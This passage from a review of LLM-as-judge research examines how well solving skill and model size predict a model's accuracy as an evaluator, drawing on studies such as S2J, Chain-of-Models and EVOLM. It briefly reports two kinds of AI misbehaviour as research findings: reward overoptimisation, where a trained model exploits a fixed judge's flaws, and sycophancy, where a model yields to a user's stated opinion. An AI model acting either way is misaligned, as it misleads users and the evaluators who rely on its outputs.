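| Research mathematics | 14% / 0.45 | 21% / 0.32 | 11% / 0.57 | 8% / 0.31 |
| Factual questions | 35% / 0.75 | 33% / 0.77 | 42% / 0.67 | 80% / 0.80 |
| GPQA | 37% / 0.48 | 26% / 0.55 | 42% / 0.47 | 73% / 0.76 |

DeepSeek-V4-flash shows the clearest contrast. It judges well on GPQA, where it solves most problems, and badly on mathematics, where it solves only 8%. That figure may understate its ability, because it ran out of space before giving an answer on 75% of the mathematics problems. Inability alone also can't explain its AUC of 0.31 on mathematics, since the questions have five options and, by the formula, even a judge that never found the right answer would score 0.375. The difference could come from mistakes it shares with the model being graded.

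Two of the small judges, DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B, solved 37% and 42% of the GPQA problems, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But they judged answers to those problems no better than chance.

The AUC figures in the table come from comparing answers to different questions, which can overstate a judge's skill. Easy questions get more right answers, so a judge that gave high scores to all answers on easy questions would seem able to tell right answers from wrong ones without reading any of them. When Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, Claude Sonnet's AUC on factual questions fell from 0.855 to 0.735, so the table's AUC figures for factual questions are probably too high. In mathematics, Sonnet's AUC rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.489.

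The study also compares Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, two models from different price tiers of the same company. At face value, the model that solved more questions was worse at judging answers on both subjects. On the factual questions, Haiku solved more than Sonnet (63.3% against 56.7%) but had a lower same-question AUC as a judge (0.634 against 0.735). On GPQA, Sonnet solved more (62.6% against 54.0%) but had the lower AUC (0.735 against 0.794).

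Each result is open to doubt. Haiku wrote the answers that both models judged, so it may have approved its own mistakes on the factual questions. The GPQA figures lack the same-question correction and come from a sample with only 57 wrong answers. The solving scores also depend on whether unfinished attempts count as wrong. Sonnet was right on 84.0% of the GPQA problems it answered, but 62.6% of all of them.

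### Problems that a model solves but misjudges

Good average scores in solving and judging could hide failures on individual problems. In one problem from *S2J*, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the answer is 8 + 2 = 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly, but when it judged two answers to the same problem, it approved 4 and criticised 10.

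Sun and colleagues call this the solve-to-judge gap. They measure it as the share of solved problems on which the model's verdict is wrong:

gap = P(wrong verdict | problem solved)

A judge that always used its solution correctly would have a gap of zero, and one that ignored its solution and guessed would have a gap of 50%. Average gaps ranged from 13.9% for RM-R1, a 32B critic model, to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model had the smaller gap in all six pairs, so the larger models solved more problems and made better use of their solutions.

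Measuring how much solving helps also requires the error rate on problems the model did not solve. If s is the share of problems solved and e is the share of wrong verdicts overall, that rate is (e − s × gap)/(1 − s). For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, it is (0.379 − 0.527 × 0.337)/0.473, or about 0.43. The last column of the table comes from this calculation.

| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Solved (%) | Right verdicts on solved problems (%) | Right verdicts on unsolved problems (%) |
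|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 66.3 | about 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.7 | 75.5 | about 59 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.1 | 71.9 | about 50 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.6 | 83.2 | about 60 |

All four models judged better on problems they could solve, by 9 to 23 points. Some of this advantage may arise because solved problems also tend to be easier to judge. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on MATH were right about 66% of the time on problems it solved and 68% on those it did not, so being able to solve a problem made no visible difference.

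Luck in solving also accounts for some of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B got 32% of the GPQA questions right, and guessing among four options would get 25%. If it could solve some questions and guessed on the rest, it could solve only about 9%, and most of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Its 44.5% gap on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that it misjudges answers to questions it can solve. Guessing rarely works on MATH, where the gap was still 33.7%, but the models' outputs were partly random, so a model may solve a problem once yet fail on other attempts.

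### Controlling for whether the judged answer is right

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges question by question. Three weaker models answered questions from seven datasets. Each judge answered the same questions and then decided whether each weaker model's answer was correct, which gave 4,200 verdicts per judge on MMLU-Pro.

For each verdict, the researchers recorded whether the judge had solved the question (G), whether the verdict was right (J) and whether the judged answer was correct (A). A correlation between G and J is not enough to show that solving skill predicts judging skill, because A can produce that correlation by itself. When a question is easy, the judge is more likely to solve it and the answer being judged is more likely to be correct. Judges also tend to approve answers, and approval is the right verdict whenever the answer is correct.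 On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that the judges approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

Imagine a judge that approves 90% of answers without regard to its own solution. It grades 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.

| Judged answers | Judge solved the question | Right verdicts if solved | Right verdicts if not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct | 80 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
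| 100 wrong | 30 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| All 200 | 110 | 75 of 110 (68%) | 25 of 90 (28%) |

Within either of the top two rows, the judge is equally accurate whether or not it solved the question. In the bottom row, its accuracy is higher on solved questions (68%) than on unsolved ones (28%) only because most of the solved questions came with correct answers.

Partial correlation removes this effect. It measures how closely G and J are related after taking out what each shares with A:

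r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

In the example, r(G,J) is about 0.40, r(G,A) is about 0.50 and r(J,A) is 0.80. Since 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, the partial correlation is zero.

In the real data, a weak link between solving and judging remains. The main results include 33 partial correlations, one for each of 11 judges on each of three datasets. All were positive, but 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, which has the most data, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. The researchers infer that judging is largely independent of solving, which is a stronger claim than these correlations support.

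Correlations between yes-or-no outcomes often cannot reach 1. If a judge solves 70% of questions and gives the right verdict 85% of the time, the plain correlation is at most 0.64, even when every wrong verdict falls on a question the judge could not solve. Partial correlation also combines correct and wrong answers into one figure, although solving a question probably helps most in spotting a wrong answer. The highest values in the study, 0.44 and 0.46, come from a dataset of writing tasks. There, "solving" meant choosing the better of two responses and "judging" meant checking such a choice, so the two tasks were nearly the same.

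The weak link between solving and judging is still surprising, because the standard prompt told the judges to solve the question before giving a verdict. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging wrong answers to questions they had solved correctly on their own. A judge that reads an answer before solving the problem may follow the answer's reasoning and make the same mistake.

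Lin and colleagues tested a remedy by putting the judge's own earlier answer into the prompt as a reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values then exceeded 0.5. Some increase was inevitable, since a judge that only compares answers with its own will be right mostly when its own answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved verdicts once the judge could solve more than about half of the questions. Below that, the harm from its wrong answers outweighed the benefit from its correct ones.

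The link also seems to grow with model size. On MMLU-Pro, the partial correlations for Google's Gemma 3 models were 0.13 at 4 billion parameters, 0.19 at 12 billion and 0.24 at 27 billion. This agrees with the shrinking gaps in *S2J*, though these results cover only one model family on one dataset.

### Whether judging is a single skill

Asking whether skill at solving problems predicts skill at judging answers treats judging as a single skill. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* by scoring seven judges on eight conditions. Four conditions test whether a judge notices a type of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim or the omission of an essential qualification. Three test whether the judge is unaffected by changes to the style, length or order of the answers. The last tests whether the judge's explanation identifies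 the real error.

GPT-4o inserted the errors into answers to 2,092 questions from medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. In a medical answer, an omission might leave out which patients should avoid a drug. The judges ranked in much the same order on invented facts, length, answer order and explanations, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.96. The researchers call this a general-capability cluster, although they measured only judging, not problem-solving.

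Omissions did not fit the cluster, and the ranking of judges on them was almost the reverse of the ranking on invented facts, with a correlation of −0.86. The table shows the scores as percentages of correct verdicts. To score in the length test, a judge had to be right both before and after GPT-4o padded the flawed answer to about twice its length.

| Judge | Invented facts | Omissions | Length |
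|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 93 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 92 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 95 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 94 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 95 | 51 |

Six of the seven judges scored between 92% and 95% on omissions, so most of that ranking depends on tiny differences. The correlation is also one of 28 between pairs of conditions, each based on seven judges, and the researchers present it only as a description of these judges. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted the errors instead of GPT-4o, the ranking on invented facts stayed the same, but the ranking on omissions correlated only weakly with the original (0.25).

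A preference for longer answers could also produce this pattern. Dropping a qualification usually shortens an answer, so a judge that favours length would tend to pick the complete answer without noticing what the other lacked. The three judges that padding misled most often all did well on omissions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be less accurate on omissions than Claude Haiku 4.5, a lower-tier model in the same family. The best evidence comes from the full set, which has 523 omission items and was not selected by judge error. Sonnet trailed Haiku there by seven points, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. Two smaller sets gave mixed results. On 245 hard items, each of which at least one judge had got wrong, Sonnet led overall (89.7% to 80.5%) but trailed on omissions (59.2% to 70.5%). Only 39 of those items tested omissions, and the 95% intervals overlap. On a separate hard set,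 built without reference to the judges' errors, Sonnet was slightly ahead on omissions (36.7% to 33.3%, on 30 items). Sonnet's apparent disadvantage is limited to one kind of error, and most of those errors came from a single model.

Other comparisons within families also vary with the test conditions. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were equally accurate at 60.7%, but GPT-4o led by 10.8 points on reasoning and by 15.4 on being right regardless of which order the answers appeared in. On JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version with misleading cues added to the answers, GPT-4o-mini was ahead on both knowledge (26.3% to 22.9%) and reasoning (28.7% to 22.4%), though the cues had pushed both models far below chance. The same cues widened Sonnet's lead over Haiku from 2–6 points to 15–27. Models from one family still resembled each other more than models from different companies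 did. Li and colleagues conclude that belonging to the same family is not enough to make one judge a safe substitute for another.

Similarly, a safety judge that does well on one measure may not do well on another. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), 13 judges decided whether requests to a chatbot were unsafe under a written policy. The researchers measured agreement with human labels, sensitivity (how often a verdict changed when the prompt explained an unfamiliar term) and steerability (how often it changed when the policy changed). No two of these measures were significantly correlated. The best judges on one dataset were often not the best on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst on requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the best on English requests containing recent slang and events.

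With only 13 judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link. Three of the 13 are models fine-tuned for safety, which may behave differently from the rest.

Alloula and colleagues tested judges on the multilingual requests under two altered policies. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. When the researchers kept the same rules but asked for category 1 or 2 instead of "unsafe" or "safe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. They were evidently able to apply the new rules but did so less often when the task was described as judging safety, which helps explain how a model can fail to use a skill it has. Missing knowledge was also a limit, since explaining unfamiliar terms improved verdicts on the slang dataset.

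### Whether training one skill changes the other

Training experiments are the evidence here that comes closest to testing whether solving and judging rely on separate mechanisms. Two of the critic models in *S2J* started from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so comparing them with that model shows what training in judging changed.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | Right verdicts (%) | Right verdicts, true answer supplied (%) |
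|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6 | 64.2 | 82.9 |
| RM-R1 7B | 70.2 | 69.2 | 88.5 |
| RRM-7B | 69.3 | 69.5 | 91.5 |

Judging improved by about five points while solving hardly changed, so judging must involve something that solving scores do not measure. Both critics also improved when they had the true answer, so their training may have taught them to compare answers more carefully without adding to their knowledge.

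Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before each verdict. They rewarded the solution, the verdict or both. The verdicts in this table come from a wider benchmark that also covers programming and instruction following.

| Reward | Right verdicts (%) | Solve-to-judge gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7 | 37.3 |
| Solution only | 53.4 | 44.5 |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 30.4 |
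| Both | 65.5 | 21.1 |

Rewarding solutions alone made the verdicts worse. This is only weak evidence that the two skills compete, because that reward did not depend on the verdict and so did nothing to keep the verdicts from deteriorating. Rewarding both worked better than rewarding verdicts alone, as one would expect if a judge draws on its own solution.

The evidence firmly supports an imperfect correlation between solving problems and judging answers. Models can fail to judge answers to problems they can solve, at least on individual questions and, for some small models, across a whole subject. The evidence that models can judge what they can't solve is much weaker, since no model in these studies judged a subject well when it could solve almost none of the problems. None of the studies establishes that solving and judging use separate mechanisms. Their results fit a simpler account,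 in which a judge has to find the right answer, compare it carefully with the answer it was given, and reject what does not match. A larger model could be better at finding the right answer but worse at making the comparison, and could therefore judge worse than a smaller model even if judging is not a separate ability.

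## Using model size to choose an evaluator

A larger judge's advantage comes partly from finding the right answer itself, so size should matter less when the judge is given that answer. The choice also depends on how the verdicts will be used, because a judge that ranks systems well may be a poor choice for checking individual outputs or supplying rewards in training.

### Ranking systems and checking single outputs

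Suppose system A answers 70% of questions correctly and system B 60%. The table shows how two judges would treat them.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (H) | 95% | 75% |
| Wrong answers approved (F) | 30% | 5% |
| All of A's answers approved | 75.5% | 54.0% |
| All of B's answers approved | 69.0% | 47.0% |
| Wrong answers among A's approved ones | 11.9% | 2.8% |

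Both judges rank A above B. If a judge treats both systems alike, the gap in approval is H − F times the true gap, here 0.65 or 0.70 times 10 points, so leniency does little harm to the ranking. The order can change if the judge treats them differently. For example, a lenient judge that shared many of B's mistakes and approved 60% of its wrong answers would approve 81% of B's answers and rank B first.

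The choice between these judges matters much more for checking single outputs. The lenient judge is more accurate on A's answers (87.5% versus 81%), but wrong answers make up four times as large a share of what it approves. A team that publishes every approved answer may prefer the strict judge, even though it rejects a quarter of the right answers.

Real judges differ in this way even when their accuracy is similar. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design graded 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. The paper's leniency rate is the share of a judge's errors that are false approvals. Multiplying it by the number of errors gives the false approval counts below, which cover all six designs for each model.

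| Judge | Accuracy (%) | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9 | 32 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3 | 105 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3 | 78 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6 | 65 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1 | 208 | 6 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 133 errors each, but Sonnet, the higher-tier model, approved 27 more wrong answers than Haiku. The two models belong to different generations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never rejected a right answer, but it approved far more wrong ones than any other judge tested. The researchers suggest that it may favour the answers it graded because another Gemini model wrote them.

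A leniency rate can mislead when it appears without the counts, because a drop can look like a large gain in strictness even when false approvals increase. From the basic to the long prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's false approvals rose from 19 to 22, but its leniency rate fell from 82.6% to 28.9% because its false rejections rose from 4 to 54. Across all ten models, the long prompt reduced false approvals from about 330 to 249 but increased false rejections from 76 to 226.

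Reasoning effort had little effect on accuracy or leniency, perhaps because the judges already had the answer. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the correct label when at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer. An error shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as correct.

### Where small judges match large ones

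*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts on answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, again with the correct answer in the prompt. The judges responded either immediately, in at most ten tokens, or after reasoning. In a separate test, they rated 1,600 news summaries. The last column gives the rank correlation between their ratings and those of human experts.

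| Judge | Immediate verdict right (%) | Reasoned verdict right (%) | Correlation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6 | 87.8 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 | 87.4 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5 | 87.9 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73.9 | 79.9 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.7 | 76.9 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.5 | 86.6 | 0.32 |

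When Qwen3 models give an immediate verdict, accuracy rises by almost 20 points from 0.6B to 4B, but by only two points from 4B to 14B. When they reason first, the three largest models are within half a point of one another. The best judge in the study, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time, 1.7 points more than Qwen3 4B with reasoning. A small judge that has the correct answer can therefore come close to a large one, provided it is not too small.

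In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3B model with reasoning was three points less accurate than the 1.5B, a difference far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Most of the gap was in mathematics, where the 3B's accuracy on one set of competition problems was 79.5%, compared with 89.1% for the 1.5B.

Labelling errors may partly explain why the gap between the 4B and 14B models looks small. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the strongest judges all scored about 79.5%, even though they were shown the right choice. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense that the test demands. The program that produced the labels may instead have misread some answers, which would limit every good judge to about the same score. If so, the remaining difference of about two points would be a large share of the judges' real errors.

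Model size remained more useful for choosing an evaluator of summaries, where there was no correct answer to compare with. Qwen3 1.7B nearly matched the 4B model at checking answers, but its ratings of summaries correlated only half as strongly with human ratings as the 4B model's did. Its success at checking answers would have been a poor guide to how well it rated summaries.

Training can matter as much as size for open-ended ratings. On MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4 fell to ninth of the 16 judges, with a rank correlation of 0.21, while Phi-4-Reasoning, which has the same number of parameters, came first with 0.57. This test used only 80 conversations. Its reference scores came from two large language models, so the correlations measure agreement with those models, not with people.

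### A larger sibling as a checker

Some teams have to keep a small judge because of cost or because they must run it on their own computers. They could use a larger model to check its verdicts. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models* with multiple-choice questions that included a misleading cue. The checker read the question, the cue, and the first model's reasoning and answer, then gave the final answer.

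The cues were a claimed majority, a claimed expert opinion, an irrelevant distraction and a user's stated opinion. Giving in to the user's opinion is called sycophancy. Each figure below is the percentage of correct answers on 200 questions.

| Cue | Qwen2.5 7B alone | Qwen2.5 72B alone | 7B checked by 72B | 72B checked by GPT-4o | 72B checked by GLM-5 | 72B checked by Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
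| Majority | 67.0 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 88.7 | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| Expert | 45.4 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 50.0 |
| Distraction | 83.5 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 80.5 |
| User's opinion | 82.0 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 89.0 | 71.5 |

For the first three cues, the 72B model removed about half of the 7B model's errors. When the cue was the user's opinion, it made the result worse, because the 72B model is more sycophantic here. The gap of 16.5 points is too large to be due to chance. This reversal did not appear in a second test, in which the models chose between two responses and the user favoured the worse one. The 7B model was right 24.0% of the time and the 72B model 25.5%.

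Wang and colleagues conclude that a checker should come from a different family, since related models share training and probably have the same blind spots. Their comparison does not establish this, because the within-family chain starts from the 7B model, while the cross-family chains start from the 72B model. The larger sibling's weakness may be enough to explain why it corrects only some of the errors. They report that in most cases the checked answers were about as good as those the 72B model gave alone.

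There is stronger evidence that the best checker depends on the bias. Of the five checkers from other companies, GPT-4o was the best for the first three cues. But when the cue was the user's opinion, GPT-4o slightly worsened the 72B model's results, while GLM-5 improved them by 23.5 points. When the researchers used half of the questions to choose a checker for each cue and tested on the other half, 88.4% of final answers were right, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o checked every cue and 80.5% with no checker. To choose checkers this way, a team must know which bias each item contains, and it usually will not.

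A model's own resistance to a claimed majority also doesn't show how well it will check another model's answers. Kimi-K2.5 resisted a claimed majority better than any other model when it worked alone, with 87.5% right, but as a checker it lowered the 72B model's results from 83.0% to 40.0%. It must have overturned many right answers that it would have given when working alone. The checking prompt may have caused this, so a team should test the whole setup, including the prompt, and not just the two models.

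### Supplying a training signal

In training, a model learns to produce whatever its judge rewards. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that training with the most accurate judge does not necessarily produce the best model. They trained Qwen3-8B both to answer questions and to write a rubric, a short list of weighted criteria, for each question. A separate, fixed judge scored the answers against the rubric.

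Those scores were the reward for answering. The reward for writing rubrics depended on how far the judge's scores separated a recent answer from one the model had given earlier in training. The researchers assumed the recent answer was better, so they needed no human labels.

They repeated the training with judges of six sizes from the Qwen3 family. The third column gives the trained model's average over twelve benchmarks, and the last column gives the average without the two programming benchmarks.

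| Judge | Judge's accuracy on JudgeBench (%) | Trained model, all tests (%) | Trained model, no programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 34.0 | 67.9 | 66.7 |
| 1.7B | 43.4 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| 4B | 55.1 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| 8B | 58.0 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| 14B | 62.3 | 69.0 | 67.6 |
| 32B | 61.4 | 67.7 | 67.9 |

Training with the 1.7B judge produced the best model, although the four larger judges were all much more accurate. Li and colleagues argue that the content of the rubric matters more than the judge's ability. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained rubric put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144. A small judge can check that without following the proof. Li and colleagues suggest that larger judges may judge well even when the criteria are vague, so training does less to make the model write precise ones.

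Another of their tests supports this suggestion. The 8B judge scored 62.3% on JudgeBench with rubrics that the model had learned to write for the 1.7B judge, and 58.0% with rubrics written for the 8B judge. Learning to write for the smaller judge seems to have produced better rubrics. Size still helped in applying a rubric, since the 1.7B judge scored only 43.4% with the rubrics written for it.

The result for the trained models is less certain. The study reports no error bars, and without the two programming benchmarks the 32B judge comes out slightly ahead of the 1.7B. Changing settings unrelated to judge size moved the average by similar amounts. For example, it ranged from 67.9% to 69.3% depending on how often training switched between the two roles. The researchers compared those settings using the 1.7B judge, so the ones they chose may suit that judge best. The experiment is good evidence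 that a more accurate judge does not always train a better model, but it is only weak evidence that 1.7B is the best size.

The same study includes a more extreme case, Skywork-RM-V2, which other researchers had trained to score answers without a rubric. It reached 79.1% on JudgeBench, far above any of the Qwen3 judges, but the model trained with it averaged only 59.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, in which a model in training learns to exploit the flaws of a fixed reward. A test on existing answers would not reveal such flaws, because they appear only once a model is trained to get high scores. The only direct way to choose a judge for training is to run a small training trial with each candidate and test the resulting models with something other than the judge.

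### Statistics that do not describe the judge

Teams without labelled data sometimes assess a judge with reliability statistics from educational testing. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) shows that three of these mostly describe the material being judged. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. For a judge that marks each answer against a checklist,

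KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²]

where K is the number of checklist items, p_j is the share of answers that the judge credits with item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. Nothing in the formula compares a verdict with the truth.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which items each one contained. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts, but KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was almost the same for its verdicts (0.522) as for perfect ones (0.523). In a simulation with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

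This judge's KR-20 matches that of the perfect verdicts partly by luck. Scattered errors would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within particular answers, which raised it again. A larger judge could therefore get a higher KR-20 just by making more clustered mistakes.

The other two statistics have the same weakness, although they look more like measures of accuracy. At pass marks of four to seven items out of ten, perfect verdicts scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would get the same result with a fresh sample of checklist items, which is useful for assessing the checklist.

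To learn about the judge, a team needs trusted labels or must vary the judging itself, such as by rewording the instruction. Using labels, Zhu found that Haiku credited 10.4% of absent items and missed only 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite. The study covers one judge and artificial answers, but the argument about the formulas applies to any judge.

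### Testing two sizes on one's own task

A fair test compares at least two sizes from one model family, with the same version, prompt and reasoning mode, on labelled items from the task the judge will do. If the judge compares pairs, it should see each pair in both orders. Some items should lack the evidence needed for a verdict or contain evidence that contradicts the answer, and the prompt should let the judge abstain. The results should show separately how often the judge falsely approved, falsely rejected and abstained.

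The number of items depends on the difference that matters. As in McNemar's test, only the items on which exactly one of the two judges is right count. Let d be the share of such items and δ the difference in accuracy. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of items needed is

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

If only the larger judge is right on 9% of items and only the smaller is right on 6%, then d is 0.15, δ is 0.03, and n is about 1,300.

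| Difference in accuracy | Items needed if d is 0.15 |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 1,300 |
| 5 points | about 470 |
| 10 points | about 115 |

With 200 items, such a test would usually detect only differences of almost eight points or more. If one judge is right and the other wrong on 30% of items instead of 15%, detecting a three-point difference takes about 2,600 items. When comparing false approvals, only wrong answers count toward these numbers, because a right answer can't be falsely approved. Several answers to the same question also add less information than the same number of answers to different questions.

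A team comparing two judges does not need to label every item. When the only possible verdicts are "right" and "wrong", two judges that agree are either both correct or both mistaken, so the items they agree on do not affect the difference in their accuracy. A team can run both judges on 1,300 items and label only the 200 or so on which they disagree. At two minutes each, that takes under seven hours instead of 43. The team can then tell which judge is more accurate and which approves more wrong answers, but to estimate each judge's overall error rate, it also has to label a sample of the items on which they agree.

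A team has to repeat the test when the model changes, even if its size stays the same, as the two versions of Mistral-Small showed. A changed prompt is also a reason to retest, because the long prompt strongly affected DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Size as a cheap first filter

A team with dozens of candidate models does not have time to test them all. Size is arguably a reasonable guide, since it is easy to look up and identifies the better evaluator more often than not. It is most reliable for large gaps within one family. In Qwen3, for example, a team could drop the 0.6B model without testing it, since it was far behind at checking answers and its ratings of summaries were almost unrelated to human ratings. Size is also a sensible default for roughly ranking very different systems, where small errors would not change the order.

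Size is much less useful for choosing between models of neighbouring sizes, such as Qwen3 4B and 8B, or between a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with fewer active parameters. It is even less useful across families. For example, when giving immediate verdicts, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the larger Qwen2.5 7B.

Filtering by size is also unsafe when one kind of error is especially harmful. Qwen2.5 72B is more accurate than the 7B model when averaged over the four misleading cues, so the filter would keep it. But the 72B model is also more sycophantic, which is a problem for a team whose users often state their own opinion.
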